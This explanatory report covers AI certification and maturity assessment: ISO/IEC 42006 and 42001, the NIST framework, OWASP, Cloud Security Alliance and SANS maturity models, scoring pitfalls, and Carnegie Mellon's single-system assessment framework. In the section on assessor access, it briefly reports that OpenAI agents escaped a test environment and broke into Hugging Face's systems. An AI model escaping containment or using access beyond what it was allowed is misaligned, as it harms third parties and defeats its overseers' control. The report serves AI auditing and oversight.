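ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. It also bars the certifier from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The certifier may teach public courses if it gives only generic information, and may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit if it recommends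 no specific solution.

These rules address assessors who recommend a fix and later grade it. They don't remove a more basic conflict of interest, because the company usually chooses and pays its certifier and can switch to another.

The draft also requires auditors to know about AI methods, the relevant law, and the client's industry and products. Experience with medical imaging would not by itself qualify someone to audit a billing agent. A team can pool its knowledge, so no single auditor needs all of it. However, ISO lets each certifier decide how deep the knowledge must be, so two certifiers could set quite different standards. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the edition published by the UK standards body BSI, cites the newness of the market as a reason for specific competence criteria.

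Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for damage that arises when an organisation fails in its duties under ISO/IEC 42001. A note in the draft explains that this is not product liability. So if a certified billing agent gives a customer the wrong deadline, the certifier's insurance is not meant to compensate the customer for a faulty product.

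The standard also keeps product certification separate. A scheme that certifies AI products can reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks, but a company that wants a mark of conformity on its product must go through that scheme. The label "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the billing agent's web page would therefore mislead customers who took it to describe the agent.

### The evidence for one control

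Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, is the closest Annex A comes to testing a model's behaviour. It requires the organisation to define and document how it will check the system, and to specify criteria for using those checks. An auditor could ask the billing company for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it would show | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The test plan and release criteria, with dates and approvals | The company decided what to test before it saw the results | Somebody may have copied the criteria from a template |
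| The impact assessment | The criteria reflect possible harm to customers | It may omit an important harm |
| Test logs for the current version | Staff carried out the plan | The tests may be too easy |
| Records of a version that failed | The company acts on bad results | There may have been no failure yet |
| An interview with a tester | Staff understand the criteria and can stop a release | The tester may be reluctant to criticise a manager |

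The fourth item is perhaps the most useful. Almost any company can produce a test plan, but a record of a delayed release shows that the company gave up something it wanted because of a test.

Even with all this evidence, the auditor checks the agent against the company's own criteria. For example, two companies might have similar billing agents. The first will not release an agent that leaks records in more than one in 10,000 conversations. It finds a rate of one in 5,000 and releases the agent anyway, so the auditor records a nonconformity. The second allows leaks in one in 100 conversations and finds a rate of one in 200, so it passes even though its agent leaks 25 times as often as the first company's.

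The second company's auditor has some grounds for objecting. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which would include data protection law, and a limit of one in 100 is hard to reconcile with an honest impact assessment. A good auditor would press the company on both points, but the standard contains no numerical limit the auditor could cite, so this depends on the auditor's knowledge and persistence.

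### The NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, under a law Congress passed in 2020. The framework is free and intended for organisations of every size and sector. *AI RMF 1.0* describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its job correctly and consistently. A trustworthy system also is safe, withstands attacks and faults, is accountable and transparent, produces outputs that people can explain and interpret, protects privacy, and is fair, which includes keeping harmful bias under control.

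The NIST framework groups AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, accountability and culture across the organisation. Map covers understanding a system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. For the billing agent, these might mean naming an owner, listing the places where untrusted text can reach the model, measuring the leak rate and limiting what the agent can read. Govern applies throughout, while an organisation can apply the other three to specific systems at specific stages.

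The functions divide into 72 more specific outcomes. The first Govern outcome is that the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal and regulatory requirements for its AI (as paraphrased in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton, 2026). Purolea, the drug manufacturer, failed at this when it relied on an AI agent to tell it about the law.

A company could show that it documents its legal requirements by producing a register of the laws that apply to each AI system, with an owner and a review date for each law. A reviewer could interview the owners to find out whether they understand the requirements. To check that the company manages them, the reviewer could trace one law to a control and then to a record of that control in use. For Purolea, this would mean tracing the rule on process validation to a validation report. The reviewer should also ask who compiled the register, because a register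 written by the same AI agent could have had the same omission.

A customer could ask for this evidence before signing a contract, and a company could hire someone to review it, but the framework requires neither. NIST does not check whether companies that claim to follow the framework actually do, so "aligned with the NIST framework" may describe a thorough programme or a brief self-assessment. The voluntary approach does have one advantage over certification: companies have less reason to hide their weaknesses when no certificate depends on what they report.

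The two documents are compatible, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the NIST framework for descriptions of roles in the AI life cycle. A company could use NIST's Map and Measure functions to do the risk work that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, then have an auditor examine the whole management system. NIST's framework describes the desired qualities of an AI system in more detail, but both documents let each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

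### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main page on the framework, still described the revision as unfinished in June 2026.

The change could affect which risks companies look for. Misinformation is seventh on OWASP's 2026 list for language models, and it was the nearest match for what went wrong at Purolea. A revised framework could still cover false output under validity and reliability, so removing the word "misinformation" would not necessarily remove the risk from a company's tests. Deleting climate change would make the framework differ more from ISO/IEC 42001, which requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is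 a relevant issue. Any company that says it follows the NIST framework should now state which version.

NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced plans for one on critical infrastructure, including the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices, but the concept note does not yet contain anything an assessor could check. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, still lists both the framework and the note. The page has that title because President Trump ordered agencies that month to stop using the term "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

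A third document, the Cyber AI Profile, extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. NIST planned a workshop on a preliminary draft for January 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile adds AI priorities to existing frameworks without replacing them. Although no law requires companies to follow the profile, the firm thinks regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

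### What a certificate supports

The billing company's certificate supports a claim such as "From March 2026, the company has run an AI management system for its customer-service agents that meets ISO/IEC 42001." This is useful because outside auditors have checked that the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes, at least in the sample they examined.

The certificate does not support the claim that version 4 of the agent leaks records in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. The auditors may never have used the agent, and they had no common threshold for judging it. Critics can fairly object that the certificate attests only to process. The auditors may review outcome evidence, such as test logs, but they use it mainly to check that the company followed its plan.

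A certificate's scope can also mislead buyers. A company could certify only the small team that runs an internal chatbot, then put the certificate on the sales page for a medical product. The certificate would state its scope, but many customers will notice only the logo. The company also has some discretion over who sees its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary. Buyers should therefore ask for both documents and check that they cover the product on sale.

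Defenders of certification can fairly reply that a company's processes stay in place when its models change. If the billing company replaces its model every three months, it will use 12 models during one three-year certificate. A test log for version 4 gives almost no information about the other 11, but the duty to reassess the risks applies to every replacement. ISO/IEC 42001 was written with such changes in mind. Its introduction notes that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use, and that their use must remain responsible as they change.

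This reply is convincing about whether somebody will test the next model, but much weaker about whether that model will be safe, since the company may test for the wrong things or accept a high rate of failure. The company can also lose its best testers, or cut the time it allows for testing, months before the next surveillance audit. The buyer of a billing agent would do well to ask for the certificate, recent test results against a stated limit, and a contract that requires the tests to be repeated when the model changes.

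The defence also assumes that better management leads to fewer harmful failures, which is largely untested. Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified companies would not be enough to test it. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make it look more effective than it is. But Annex A includes channels for outsiders to report harm, so certified companies may record more incidents because they hear about more of them.

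Time is another obstacle. ISO published its rules for certifiers in July 2025, so no company can complete a three-year certification cycle under them before July 2028. A useful study would follow companies before and after certification, compare them with similar companies that never applied, and count incidents using sources other than the companies' own reports, such as regulators' findings.

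## Organisational maturity: the OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance models

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company passed its audit, but not whether it barely passed or runs an excellent AI programme. A maturity model grades a company's practices, usually on a scale of three to five levels. If the team behind the billing agent tests every release and the team behind the recruitment tool tests only sporadically, a maturity assessment should show the difference and help managers decide what to fix next.

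### From software contractors to security teams

The best-known maturity model, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), began in 1986, when the US government asked the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University for a way to judge whether its software contractors were capable of doing the work. Watts Humphrey brought the SEI a framework from IBM, where Ron Radice and colleagues had adapted it from the five stages of quality management in a 1979 book by Philip Crosby. The SEI developed this framework into the CMM, and *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) set out its levels.

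1. Initial: staff improvise, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: basic project management lets teams repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. Defined: every project uses a version of one documented process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its work and can predict results within known limits.
5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements to prevent defects and improve the process.

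The model is based on the assumption that more consistent practice gives better results. Paulk and colleagues distinguish an organisation's process capability from its performance. Capability is the range of results to expect from following the process, and performance is the results the organisation actually gets. If capability rises with maturity, a buyer can use a contractor's maturity level to predict how the next project will go.

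Paulk and colleagues qualify this prediction. They note that Level 1 organisations frequently make products that work, though often late and over budget. They also warn that after a radical change of technology, a project can fall short of what the organisation can usually do because its staff are still learning. Language models are such a change for most companies, so a firm that earned a high level for its billing software should not assume that the level applies to its billing agent.

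OWASP, the foundation that publishes the vulnerability lists, applied the approach to security in its Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM). Whereas the CMM gives an organisation a single level, SAMM grades 15 security practices separately, so a company can learn that it handles incidents well but does very little testing.

### The OWASP AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP released the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), an AI version of SAMM, in August 2025, according to *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Cycode. *Building Trustworthy AI*, a SecurityCareers.help article for security professionals, describes AIMA's eight domains.

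| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI principles | Ethics and social impact, transparency, fairness |
| Governance | Strategy and metrics, policy and compliance, training |
| Data management | Data quality, accountability for data, training data |
| Privacy | Collecting no more data than necessary, privacy by design, users' control |
| Design | Threat assessment, security architecture, security requirements |
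| Implementation | Secure building, secure deployment, fixing defects |
| Verification | Security tests, tests against requirements, architecture reviews |
| Operations | Incidents, events, day-to-day management |

Each practice within a domain has three levels above a starting point of zero. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes Level 1 as ad-hoc awareness. The criteria are split into two streams. "Create & Promote" covers setting up an activity and getting people to do it, and "Measure & Improve" covers checking whether it works and improving it.

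To score a practice, an assessor asks yes-or-no questions at each level. A company reaches a level only if it answers yes to every question for that level and the levels below it. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus. The table uses invented questions to show how this might work for security testing at the billing company.

| Level | Create & Promote | Measure & Improve |
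|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do teams test AI systems before release? Yes | Does somebody record the results? Yes |
| 2 | Do all teams use the same method? Yes | Do managers track the failures it finds? No |
| 3 | Do tests run after every change? No | Does the company revise its tests after incidents? No |

The company scores 1+. This strict rule makes it hard to gain credit for advanced work while skipping the basics, but it can also give odd results. If the company did everything else in the table but recorded no test results, it would fail to reach Level 1. It would share a score with companies that do no security testing, even though OWASP intends Level 0 to mean no appreciable activity.

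Assessors can gather the answers in two ways. In a lightweight assessment, they rely on interviews and documents, with little checking. This gives a quick overview, which is often enough for an initial map of what a company does, according to SecurityCareers.help. A detailed assessment adds evidence that people carry out the activities, such as training records, project documents and model performance reports. The assessor also collects data on the success metrics OWASP supplies for each practice.

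Lightweight and detailed assessments can give quite different pictures of the same company. Suppose the head of engineering says, and believes, that teams test AI systems before release. A lightweight assessment would record a yes. In a detailed assessment, the assessor might compare the release log with the test records and find tests for only 12 of the last 20 releases. The head of engineering was describing the normal procedure, which teams did not always follow. Maturity is supposed to measure consistency, so the detailed result is much closer to what a reader of the score would want to know.

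OWASP SAMM's *Step 2*, the parent model's instructions for assessors, recommends the evidence-based version "only when you need absolute certainty about the scores". This condition is too strict, because a customer deciding whether to share its data with the billing company would want some evidence even if it didn't need certainty.

### How an average can hide a zero

AIMA produces a score for each practice, and a company can plot the scores on a chart to see its weak points. Boards and customers often want a single number instead. Averaging the scores provides one, but it can hide the weakness that matters most. The table compares two imaginary companies on eight AIMA practices, ignoring pluses.

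| Practice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | 2 |
| Policy and compliance | 3 | 2 |
| Data quality | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy by design | 3 | 2 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Secure deployment | 3 | 2 |
| Security testing | 0 | 2 |
| Incident management | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.1** | **2.0** |
| **Minimum** | **0** | **2** |

Company A never tests its systems for security and scores zero there, but its three good scores elsewhere still give it the higher average. A minimum rule, which uses only the lowest score, would give Company A a zero and Company B a two.

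The problem gets worse as an assessment covers more practices, because each one then has less effect on the headline score. If a company's score on one of n practices drops from s to zero, its average falls by s/n. A drop from two to zero lowers the average by 0.25 across eight practices but by only 0.08 across 24, a change that rounding would hide.

Averaging is also doubtful because it treats every step between levels as the same size. Paulk and colleagues call the CMM's levels an ordinal scale, which ranks them but doesn't measure how far apart they are. They estimate that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 can take several years, and that each later move usually takes about two.

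Yet averages are common. In OWASP SAMM, assessors average the answers within each practice and then add up the results, and a sum hides a zero just as an average does. A minimum, however, discards most of the information, so Company A could improve seven practices without changing its score. It also lowers companies' scores for lacking practices they don't need. The billing company buys a finished model, so a zero for training data would be weak evidence about its safety. Under SAMM's instructions, assessors identify activities that don't apply and account for them in the score.

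The training organisation SANS uses a compromise in its *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026). A company answers five questions on each of three pillars: protecting AI, using AI for security and governing AI. The tool calculates a weighted score on a five-stage scale, then caps the overall stage at one above the lowest pillar. If the same cap applied to the eight practices above, Company A would get a one. (SANS has a separate cap for the governance pillar, but the general cap already has this effect, because governance can't score below the lowest pillar.) The cap uses pillar scores rather than individual answers, so four good answers in a pillar could still offset a very bad one.

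*ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems, combines the two methods by adding up the points within each of four sections and taking the lowest section total as the result. For most readers, the simplest solution is to see every score, or at least the lowest one next to the average.

### The Cloud Security Alliance model

The *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, published in May 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, is narrower in scope than AIMA. It grades a company's security programme, meaning the people, tools and routines that protect all its uses of AI. The model has 12 categories in three domains.

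| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organisation management; identity and access; security monitoring |
| Structural | Infrastructure; models; applications; data |
| Procedural | Risk and suppliers; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |

Its five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient, which follow the CMM but rename the top two. At Level 1 a company has no coordinated AI security, so there is nothing to measure. From Level 2 upwards, each category has one to three control objectives at each level, for a total of 48 to 144. Each objective is a short statement of something that should be true of the company, labelled with the kinds of AI deployment it applies to. The billing company reaches its model through a supplier's interface, so it can ignore objectives that apply only to companies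 running models on their own machines.

A companion document explains why each objective indicates a certain level and what an assessor should look at, such as logs, settings, register entries, training records or decision records. For the model category, an assessor at the billing company might check whether it keeps a register of approved models, and then whether the version now used to answer customers is on it. The register is better evidence than a policy requiring one, because the assessor can compare the register with what is running.

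The objectives are only indicators of a company's level, however. The Cloud Security Alliance chose them because they distinguish one level from the next, and says that a company that meets one is probably at or near that level. A company may replace an objective with another that represents the same level. This helps companies that work in unusual ways, but two companies at Level 3 may have met different objectives. A company can also meet the few objectives on the list while neglecting the wider practices they are supposed to indicate.

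The Alliance deliberately focuses its model on security programmes, contrasting it with others that deal with AI governance or individual projects. It assumes that a company already has an ordinary security programme. Its separate controls catalogue and supplier questionnaire cover the security of particular AI systems. The model has a governance category, which includes ethics and safety reviews for high-risk uses, but mainly because a security programme needs governance to function. A billing agent that gives customers the wrong payment deadline could harm many people without affecting most of the 12 scores.

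AIMA covers more of these topics. The Alliance says that OWASP's AI work, including AIMA, mainly takes the point of view of developers and application security engineers. That description fits OWASP's top-ten lists better than it fits AIMA, which has whole domains for privacy and responsible AI. Companies worried about unfair or misleading systems would therefore learn more from AIMA. The Alliance's model will probably be easier to implement for those worried mainly about attackers, because its categories resemble the way security departments divide their work.

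According to Cycode, two competing models appeared in June 2026, one from OWASP itself and the other from the consultancy Accenture and the SEI, where the CMM began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that the presenters of OWASP's framework for agents reduced it to a few decisions: find the most advanced agents in use, start with the riskiest, and either invest in better controls or restrict what the agents may do.

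### Do higher scores predict better results?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 and designers of maturity models have to assume that better management leads to fewer failures. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) tested this assumption for conventional software, using 30 products from one division of a large information technology firm. The division wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996 while working to improve its processes. The study measured maturity on the CMM scale and quality by counting the defects that developers found and those that customers found in acceptance testing.

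Higher maturity was associated with significantly fewer defects, after adjustment for each product's size and complexity. A 1 per cent increase in quality was associated with 0.45 per cent shorter development time and 0.61 per cent less effort, mainly because staff had less work to redo. Quality rose with each round of improvement, but by less each time. A later paper on the 30 products, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), found that the mature processes themselves took extra effort, but that the savings from better quality outweighed it.

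This evidence supports the assumption, and it uses defect counts where many studies would rely on managers' opinions. But it comes from one division of one firm. The division's staff presumably also gained experience and got better tools over those 12 years, and the 1998 regressions don't adjust for the passage of time. Some of the apparent benefit of maturity may therefore come from other changes.

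Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations, all rated at CMM Level 5. Most of the factors that earlier researchers had linked to effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects, which fits the idea that mature organisations get more predictable results. The sample included no projects from lower levels, so the study can't show how much an organisation gains by reaching Level 5.

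It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI security. Customers who test a product before accepting it will find many of its defects, whoever made it, but the number of recorded breaches depends on how many attackers target a company and whether it notices them. Mature companies, like certified ones, may therefore record more breaches. In addition, Harter and colleagues counted defects in code that stayed the same until somebody changed it, whereas a billing agent can give different answers to the same question.

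Some of the evidence for AI maturity models comes from calculations instead of observations. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a governance model for AI agents, with five levels and 12 domains. Its evidence is a simulation in which more mature organisations had fewer incidents and fewer agents running out of control. A simulation can show what would happen if certain controls worked as the modeller expects, but it can't show whether they do. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) presents a maturity model for companies whose employees use their own AI tools. The paper assigns fixed values to the model and describes it as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical". It reports that the trends kept the same direction when some of the values were varied, which makes the result less arbitrary but does not test it against any real company.

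The Cloud Security Alliance's model has a different kind of support, which is the use of an earlier model. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* explains that the new model copies the structure of the Alliance's older one for cloud security, which has been "doing real work in real programs for years". Hundreds of organisations have used that older model. Their experience is a good reason to think security managers will find the AI version practical, but it doesn't show that companies with higher scores suffer fewer breaches.

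A score also has to be repeatable before it can predict anything. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested this for its own model, which grades one released version of an AI agent from zero to seven "stripes". Language models judged the code and documentation of 30 public agents. When the judges saw the same evidence a second time, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw. Human assessors of whole companies may do better or worse, but they cannot read every document in a large organisation either, and their choice of what to read can change the result.

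Naik and colleagues also record the strength of the evidence separately from the rating, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. An agent can't get more than two stripes until somebody has shown its safety features working in actual runs. The researchers had only code and documents, so none of the 30 agents got more than two. AIMA users could similarly mark each score as based on an interview, a document or a verified record, so that readers can see how well supported a Level 2 score is.

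### Self-assessment and what the scores are for

Companies usually score themselves or hire someone to help. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the results. It surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organisations about responsible AI practices in February and March 2024. The survey, by researchers from Stanford University and Accenture, covered both organisational maturity (such as policies, roles and training) and operational maturity (specific measures to reduce risks in AI systems). The organisations fell into these levels.

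| Level | Organisational | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

Seventy-two per cent of the companies were in the top two levels for organisational maturity, but only 7 per cent were for operational maturity. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, and warn that companies may look better prepared than they are.

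The gap is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it. A company could earn 25, 50 or 75 points out of 100 for partial progress on an organisational question, but an operational measure earned 100 points if it was fully in place and zero otherwise. A company halfway through introducing everything could therefore score 50 on the organisational questions and zero on the operational measures.

The survey also illustrates a subtler bias, because executives answered questions only about the risks they had identified as relevant. A company partway through fixing data leaks could therefore score lower than one that had never considered them. Companies that identified more risks did have lower operational scores. Reuel and colleagues suggest that more risks make the work harder, which may be true, but the questionnaire's design could also explain some of the pattern.

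Executives may also want to look good. The researchers list this among the survey's limitations, along with the likelihood that companies with something to show were more willing to take part. They used anonymity as one remedy. OWASP SAMM also recommends considering anonymous interviews, and putting the same questions to several people. At the billing company, an engineer who knows that eight of the last 20 releases went out untested may be reluctant to say so in front of the head of engineering. SANS Institute tells companies to give themselves no more than Stage 2 for anything they can't support with a document, policy or metric. The rule is sensible, but the company being graded also has to enforce it.

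Supporters of these models can fairly reply that they designed them for planning and never offered them as proof. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment and holds that there is "no correct level of AI security maturity". It advises most companies against aiming for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only a little. A security manager who inflates the scores in a private plan mostly deceives herself and will spend money in the wrong places. For planning, the scores don't need to be comparable between companies, or even very accurate, as long as they identify the biggest gaps.

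The reply no longer holds once somebody gains from a generous answer, as when the billing company puts "Level 3" in a sales brochure or makes a manager's bonus depend on reaching it. The history of the CMM suggests that this will happen. The SEI published a questionnaire in 1987 as a simple way to find areas for improvement, and Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often took it for the model itself. The SEI used trained teams for two separate procedures: assessments, which helped an organisation find its own problems, and evaluations, which judged whether a contractor was fit for the work. AIMA's lightweight and detailed versions differ in how much evidence the assessor checks, but a company can carry out either one on itself.

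A customer who receives a maturity score should therefore ask who did the scoring, which teams the scoring covered and what records the assessors checked. The score for each practice is also worth requesting, because a company that sends only the average may have scored zero on one or more practices.

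## Assessing one system from outside: the Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues designed a framework for outsiders to assess a single AI system at any point from the first proposal to everyday use. Such an assessment can address whether the billing agent works and whether the company should have built it, which a maturity score for the whole company would not show a customer. An assessor interviews the people who commissioned, built and use the system, examines its data, code and test results, and grades it on a published scale. The team presented the framework in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, with results from two pilots on real systems and interviews with six experts.

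### Five requirements

The framework responds to weaknesses in earlier tools. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, including questionnaires, software and detailed guides. Most were for designers and developers working on data, models and tests. Far fewer helped executives decide whether to build a system, or involved the people it would affect. Only 36.3 per cent came with any sign that their makers had checked the tools' usability or effectiveness, even when hypothetical case studies counted as checks.

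The same two researchers then led the work on the new framework, and set five requirements for it.

1. It examines both how people built the system and what resulted.
2. It covers every stage of the system's life and everyone with a stake in it.
3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. It comes with evidence that people can use it and that it works.

Careful design can satisfy the first four, but the fifth depends on trials.

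### Who answers which questions

The assessor's first tool is a responsibility matrix. Its rows are six groups of people: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. Its columns are five stages: deciding what to build and why, preparing data, building the model, testing, and deploying and monitoring the system. The assessor records in each cell how much responsibility that group had at that stage. For the billing agent, the leader might be the head of customer service, the end-users the call-centre staff who take over difficult conversations, and the impacted community the customers. The published matrix is blank because responsibilities differ between projects.

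The completed matrix helps the assessor decide whom to question most closely about each stage. The second tool, an interview protocol, supplies the questions. The assessor asks everyone some general questions, such as who should own the key decisions. Leaders are also asked which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. The assessor asks developers how they dealt with missing data, and members of impacted communities how the system could affect them.

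Under the protocol, assessors ask only leaders and designers specific questions about whether to build the system. Call-centre staff who thought the billing agent was pointless could say so only in answer to a general question. But assessors also ask leaders whom they consulted, so a good assessor could compare the leaders' account with the staff's.

### Grading process and outcome separately

The third tool is a maturity matrix for assessing a single system, unlike the models in the previous section, which grade whole organisations. It has 41 subcategories across the five stages. The assessor rates each subcategory twice, once for process and once for outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The table gives shortened criteria for one subcategory, organisational feasibility, which is how well the system fits the way people already work.

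| Rating | Process: what the team did | Outcome: how well the system fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | It never considered how people do the task today or where the system would fit in | The old way of working is better in every relevant respect |
| Basic | It considered how people do the task today, but has gaps, such as a lack of approval for its plan | The system follows some of the organisation's best practices, but forces major changes and fits poorly |
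| Intermediate | It has approval for its plan, but could have consulted more people or documents | The system follows most best practices and fits overall, despite major changes |
| Industry-Leading | It has approval for its plan and no such gap | The system follows best practices and fits the business |

Suppose the billing team spent a month with call-centre staff, who approved a plan for the agent to answer simple questions and hand over the rest. The team would earn Industry-Leading for process. But the agent hands conversations over without the customer's details, so staff must start again, and the outcome rates Basic. A second company's team consulted nobody, copied a competitor and happened to get a smooth handover. It would rate Lagging for process and Industry-Leading for outcome. A single combined rating would obscure the fact that the first team has a fault to fix, while the second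 needs to learn how its own call centre works before it changes anything.

Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) hosts the framework's materials, including a blank report template, *AI Assurance Report*. The template bases process ratings on interviews and outcome ratings on artefacts such as data, code and test results. This division is too simple, because assessors should also check the process ratings against records.

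The criteria also need editing. Many depend on words such as "some", "most" and "sufficient", which two assessors could easily interpret differently. In four of the five stages, the top outcome rating for stakeholder engagement applies when "all of the input from the relevant stakeholders has not been incorporated". The "not" is clearly a mistake, since the criterion for the deployment stage omits it, but an assessor who followed the wording would give the top rating to a team that ignored all of that input.

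### From 82 ratings to one grade

The fourth tool, the report template, turns the 82 ratings into a grade from 1 to 4 for each stage and for the system overall. The worst rating in a stage determines that stage's grade, under rules in the paper's appendix.

| Worst result in the stage | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor cannot rate something for lack of access | 1 | Inadequate access |
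| Lagging | 2 | Falls short of baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or better | 4 | Meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards |

The overall grade is the lowest stage grade. The billing agent's results might look like this.

| Stage | Worst rating | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build and why | Basic: the team compared the agent only with the existing call centre | 3 |
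| Data | Intermediate | 4 |
| Model | Intermediate | 4 |
| Testing | Lagging: nobody evaluated who benefits and who is harmed | 2 |
| Deployment and monitoring | Basic: the plan for dealing with harm does not include turning the agent off | 3 |
| **Overall** | | **2** |

If the company evaluates the benefits and harms well enough to raise every testing rating to Intermediate, the overall grade rises to 3. It would have to fix the other two weaknesses to get a 4. The report's recommendations for improvement come from the criteria for the next rating up, so a team rated Lagging learns what Basic would require.

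Under these rules, a good rating can't offset a bad one, so the overall grade doesn't hide a zero the way an average can. The report also includes all 82 ratings, so readers can see improvements that leave the grade unchanged. But having so many ratings makes the grade sensitive to mistakes. If a system deserves Intermediate or better on everything, and an assessor wrongly marks one rating in 50 below Intermediate, at random, the chance that the system gets the 4 it deserves is 0.98^82, or about 19 per cent. "State-of-the-art" is also a generous description of the top grade, because a system can get a 4 without a single Industry-Leading rating.

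### Why "inadequate access" is a grade

Kim and colleagues borrowed the wording of their grades from financial auditing, where auditors who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. Without a similar option, an assessor would have to guess or omit missing ratings, and a company could improve its result by withholding its worst records. Under the framework's rules, if the billing company refused to show its test logs, its grade would drop from 2 to 1.

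But a 1 can also hide a known failure. Suppose the assessor rates testing as Lagging and cannot get one file about the data. The overall grade becomes "inadequate access", which many readers would find less alarming than a failure to meet baseline expectations. A company that withholds one file gets the same grade as one that withholds everything. Anyone who receives a 1 should therefore look at the individual ratings.

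Outside assessors will probably have to give this grade often. *Access Denied* (2025) notes that they can rarely get broad access to both a system and the organisation behind it, which this framework needs. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI fits into larger systems, found that nearly 75 per cent used an internal approach, and that limited access to data and model parameters constrained them. Even a serious incident may not change this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

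The amount of access an assessor needs depends on the claim. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training neural networks to do the auditor's job with different amounts of model access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than a view of the model's internal workings for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. An assessor who can only send questions to the billing agent might therefore be able to compensate by asking more questions for some claims but not for others. The Carnegie Mellon rules do not define adequate access, and assessors would do well to decide it for each claim.

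Systems that use a supplier's model pose a harder problem. The billing company cannot hand over training data it never had, so on a strict reading its agent could never score above 1. Three of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted changes for these cases, such as skipping or replacing some stages. That would be sensible, provided the report states which stages the assessor skipped and the company cannot choose them itself.

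### Two pilots

The first pilot examined a tool for labelling business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed four people who had led, designed, developed or deployed it. The firm had already shut the project down, so the pilot assessed a project known to have failed.

The leader the researchers interviewed said the firm took on the project because it was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. Management pushed ahead with little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team did not adequately consult the employees who were supposed to use it, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. The researchers did not interview any of the intended users, so the account of what users wanted comes from the people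 who built the tool.

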